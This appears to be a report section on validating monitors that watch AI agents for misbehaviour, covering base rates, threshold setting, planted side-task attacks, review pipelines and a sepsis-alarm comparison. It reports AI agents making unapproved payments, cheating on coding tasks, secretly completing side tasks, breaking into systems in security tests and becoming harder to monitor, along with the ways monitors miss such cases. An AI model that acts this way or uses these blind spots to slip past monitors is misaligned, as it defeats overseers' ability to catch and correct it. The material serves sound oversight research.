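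Reynolds argues that the problem is more general, because good evidence for each step of an argument doesn't automatically support the whole argument. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model in one study answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts by an application that searches for cases itself. Both results could be right even if the application misses a crucial case in a fifth of its drafts. Neither study would detect these omissions, and a fifth of the finished memos would be defective.

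The two studies here don't overlap, since one measures answers to questions and the other measures invented citations. The five-part comparison that Reynolds recommends, from the system tested to the period covered, would reveal this gap. Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools searched reliable databases, but a later evaluation found invented material in more than 17% of queries for two of them.

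An argument can fail even when all five parts match. Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its old payment monitor with a new one that scored higher on coding sessions. It tests both on the same 100 unapproved payments by its email assistant, 50 blatant and 50 subtle. The old monitor flags all the blatant ones, and the new monitor also flags 30 of the subtle ones. Another team then studies how human reviewers handle the flagged payments from both monitors. The reviewers stop 90% of the blatant ones but only 30% of the subtle ones.

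| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Blatant payments stopped by reviewers | 45 | 45 |
| Subtle payments stopped by reviewers | 0 | 9 |
| Total stopped | 45 | 54 |
| Total predicted from the reviewers' average | 38 | 61 |

The second team reports only that reviewers stopped 99 of 130 flagged payments, or 76%. If the company multiplies that rate by the number of payments each monitor flagged, it will expect the new monitor to prevent 23 more bad payments than the old one, but the real gain is nine.

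Both studies are accurate, and they cover the same payments, monitors and reviewers. The calculation goes wrong because the company needs

Pr(stopped | monitor) = Pr(alarm | monitor) × Pr(stopped | alarm, monitor)

and the second study gives only Pr(stopped | alarm), averaged over both monitors. The two are interchangeable only if, once a payment has been flagged, knowing which monitor flagged it says nothing more about whether reviewers will stop it. That isn't true here, because the new monitor's extra alarms are the ones that reviewers find hardest to judge.

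The company could fix the estimate without collecting new data if the second team had kept separate results for each monitor, or for blatant and subtle payments. Changes like these often don't show up in an average. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by almost seven points on average.

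A direct test of the email assistant would avoid most of these steps. Reynolds calls this replacement because the new evidence replaces the old argument rather than confirming it. If the monitor caught most of the assistant's unapproved payments, the company could rely on it for that assistant without deciding how similar email is to coding. The company would still need a separate test for forwarded private messages. In Reynolds's invented example of a law firm, the same application drafts every memo and the firm's lawyers review them all, yet 1 of 200 finished memos about one kind of employment question is defective, compared with 18 of 200 about another.

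## What can be measured in the new setting before relying on the detector?

A company can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on a new task because harmless cases are plentiful. Real misbehaviour is scarce, so the company usually has to estimate the detection rate from cases it plants itself and then argue that these resemble real ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector might catch 90% of misbehaviour and flag only 1% of harmless cases, and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

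π·d / [π·d + (1 − π)·f]

The table applies this to a million cases.

| Base rate | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the last row, catching every bad case would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct.

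The reviewers' workload hardly depends on the base rate of bad tasks, which nobody knows in a new setting. If the email assistant does 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 1,000 alarms a day, whether ten of those tasks are bad or none are.

### Resetting the threshold

An old threshold can produce far too many alarms on a new task, or too few, so the company should set a new one. It starts with a random sample of recent tasks from the new setting, or trial runs by its own staff if the agent isn't in use yet, and runs the detector on them without acting on the alarms. If an alarm will stop a whole task, each task should get a single score, the highest it reaches at any step. (Counting tokens instead of replies was the mistake that inflated the Apollo probe's detection rate.)

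Next, someone reads the highest-scoring tasks and removes any real misbehaviour. If the company allows 1% false alarms, a few bad cases left in the sample make almost no difference. But if it allows only 0.01%, and one task in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, those cases could make up all the tasks allowed above the threshold, which would then be set too high. The company then sets the threshold at the score that only the allowed share of harmless tasks exceeds, and checks the result on a second sample. It can't skip these steps by trusting a detector's stated confidence, which Pham and colleagues found to be unreliable in public guardrails.

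The sample needs to be large, because only the few tasks above the threshold determine where the threshold is set. With 10,000 harmless tasks and a 1% false-alarm budget, 100 tasks exceed the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had only 120 harmless runs for a prototype test of monitors in January 2026, so with a 5% budget, about six runs determined each threshold. Some of the test's 95% confidence intervals were around 50 percentage points wide when METR accounted for the uncertainty in the thresholds, compared with at most ten if it treated the thresholds as fixed.

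Resetting the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but its effect on the detection rate depends on bad cases the company hasn't seen. For example, the coding monitor that caught 80% of cheating with 5% false alarms might score harmless email tasks higher than harmless coding sessions, raising false alarms to 30%. The company then raises the threshold to bring them back to 5%. The monitor still catches 80% of bad email tasks if their scores are higher by the same amount, but only 39% if they score the same as bad coding sessions did. The harmless scores are identical in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which case it is in.

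Allowing fewer false alarms also lowers the detection rate. On coding sessions, the same monitor would catch 56% of cheating at a 1% false-alarm rate and 11% at a 0.01% rate, if its scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier.

### Planting misbehaviour

A company can estimate the detection rate by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the detector flags. The usual way is to give an agent an ordinary main task and a secret side task, then show the detector the transcript with the secret instructions removed.

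METR's prototype used six main tasks, such as looking up an Austrian election result, and nine side tasks, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% without access and 78% with summaries of its reasoning, which were all METR could get.

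Some of the misses were errors of judgement. GPT-4o identified that an agent had downloaded a tool for finding security holes, but classified this as something that could be part of the main task. Other misses occurred because the transcript was too long for the monitor. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fit 23% of the transcripts into its context window, and METR counted each of these as a suspicion score of zero. A company should find out how its own monitor handles a transcript it can't read, because a default score of zero leaves the agent unflagged.

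The number of planted cases needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To know a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

or roughly 140 cases. For two points, it needs about 860.

These figures assume independent cases. If results within a task family are as correlated as in the earlier example with eight families, where ρ was about 0.2, a family gives at most as much information as 1/ρ, or five, independent cases, however many cases it contains. The company would then need at least 28 families, or about 40 if each had ten cases, for a total of 400 cases.

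Even a precise result describes only the planted cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and the monitor the same and found that the miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how they produced the attacks. Testing more of the attacks that were easiest to catch would only have made the 0.2% more precise. Planted cases can also contain clues that real ones would lack, such as an agent's reasoning about a "side task" that appears nowhere in its visible instructions. Griffin and colleagues conclude that using such a result as evidence about real use requires a separate argument for why the planted cases are informative, and that making a convincing one is still an open problem.

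A company can at least plant harmless errands in the same way as the harmful ones, to check whether the planting leaves clues that the monitor picks up. If the monitor flags an agent for secretly checking the weather almost as often as for secretly paying a bill, it is mostly detecting that an errand was planted.

Real incidents make better test cases where they exist. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal settings in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught originally, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But a replay can include only incidents that somebody noticed the first time, and these may be easier to detect. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents as one kind of test, along with simulated attacks, red-teaming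 and audits of current internal traffic.

### From an alarm to a person

An alarm prevents nothing if no one looks at it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) covers monitors that review transcripts of a company's own agents after the agents have acted. It recommends that companies report four figures: the share of agent output that monitors cover in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making planted attacks similar to real ones, because otherwise the review and escalation figures mean little.

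With invented numbers, it's easy to see how much a monitor's own detection rate can leave out. Say that monitors cover 95% of an agent's work and flag 90% of the attacks in it, a later filter passes on 80% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. The share of attacks that anyone acts on is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.62

According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

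Coverage can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, mentions an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another coverage problem, in a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

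The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. The four incidents also came from tests built by a single partner, so they may have been alike in ways that made them easy to find together.

Outsiders can rarely check figures like these. METR staff reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards such as monitoring. Examples that Anthropic withheld from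 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That is a good reason to be careful with published detection rates, although the review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose putting independent evaluators inside the developer to test specific claims, including that monitors run in every internal deployment and that they would detect a rogue deployment.

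### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals have already relied on a widely used detector without testing it locally. In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

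In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the AUROC was 0.63, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. At that rate, clinicians would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers estimated that clinicians who responded to each alert as it came would have to check 109, Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported, because a patient can set off many alerts long before sepsis begins or without ever developing it.

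Part of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to show when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

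Later studies showed that Michigan wasn't an exception, but also that no single site's results could represent the others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, but chance explained almost none of the variation between their results. The hospitals had used alarm thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. Outside estimates of the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

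Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each site now trains the model on its own patients and that the labels follow a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

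| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% detection | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 1.8% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC was about as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, or better. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

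The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model warned of about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42).

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, compared with 95 on the new one.

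A company with an email assistant can't copy this study, because the hospitals had 7,401 cases of sepsis and medical records that identified them. Even the hospitals' labels weren't fully independent of the model. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alarm might have prompted them to do so. The problem would be worse for a company that learns about misbehaviour mainly from its monitor's alarms. The monitor would have caught nearly every bad case the company knew of, so its detection rate would look close to 100%.

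### Checks while the detector is in use

The easiest check is to monitor the detector's scores. If it should flag 1% of 50,000 tasks a week, the company can expect about 500 alarms, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than 45 or so if the tasks are independent. A week with 300 or 700 alarms therefore means that something has changed. The drop may be more dangerous, even though it looks like good news. The company should also compare the full distribution of scores with the one from validation, since scores can drift for a while before many of them cross the threshold. But a steady alarm rate doesn't show that the detector still catches harmful work, because nearly all the scores come from harmless work.

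Unfamiliar inputs need a separate check because a detector can give a low score to something it has never seen. A company can list every tool that appeared in the validation data and send any task that uses a new one to a person or a stronger monitor, whatever score the detector gives it. To find less obvious changes, the company can train a classifier to tell current tasks from the validation sample. If the classifier does much better than chance, the company should find out which differences the classifier is using and whether they could affect detection.

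Reviewers should also read some of the tasks the monitor did not flag. A random sample of these finds very few missed cases. With one bad task in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90%, the monitor misses ten bad tasks in every million, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged tasks has about a 1% chance of finding one. Reading more of the tasks that scored just below the threshold improves the odds. If half of the missed cases are in the top 1% of unflagged scores, reading 1,000 tasks from that group gives a 39% chance of finding at least one. A smaller random sample is still worth keeping because the other missed cases have lower scores, and reviewers would not otherwise see them.

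Some changes should lead to a new validation straight away, without waiting for these checks to reveal a problem.

| What has changed | What to do again |
|---|---|
| The subject model, including further training | Refit or repair any probe, reset the threshold, rerun the planted cases |
| The monitor's model, instructions or inputs | Reset the threshold, rerun the planted cases |
| The agent's tools or kinds of task | Check that the monitor receives the evidence, plant new cases, reset the threshold |
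| The usual length of a task | Measure false alarms per task, plant cases in long transcripts |
| The rules about what counts as misbehaviour | Relabel the test cases, then measure both error rates |
| A filter or review step after the alarm | Follow planted cases all the way to a person |
| Someone finds misbehaviour that the monitor missed | Plant variations of it and estimate how many others the monitor would miss |

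The case in the first row may come up most often, and a new model may be harder to monitor than the last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A company that reruns only its false-alarm test after an update wouldn't notice this, because a model that hides its misbehaviour better can look the same as before when it does honest work.
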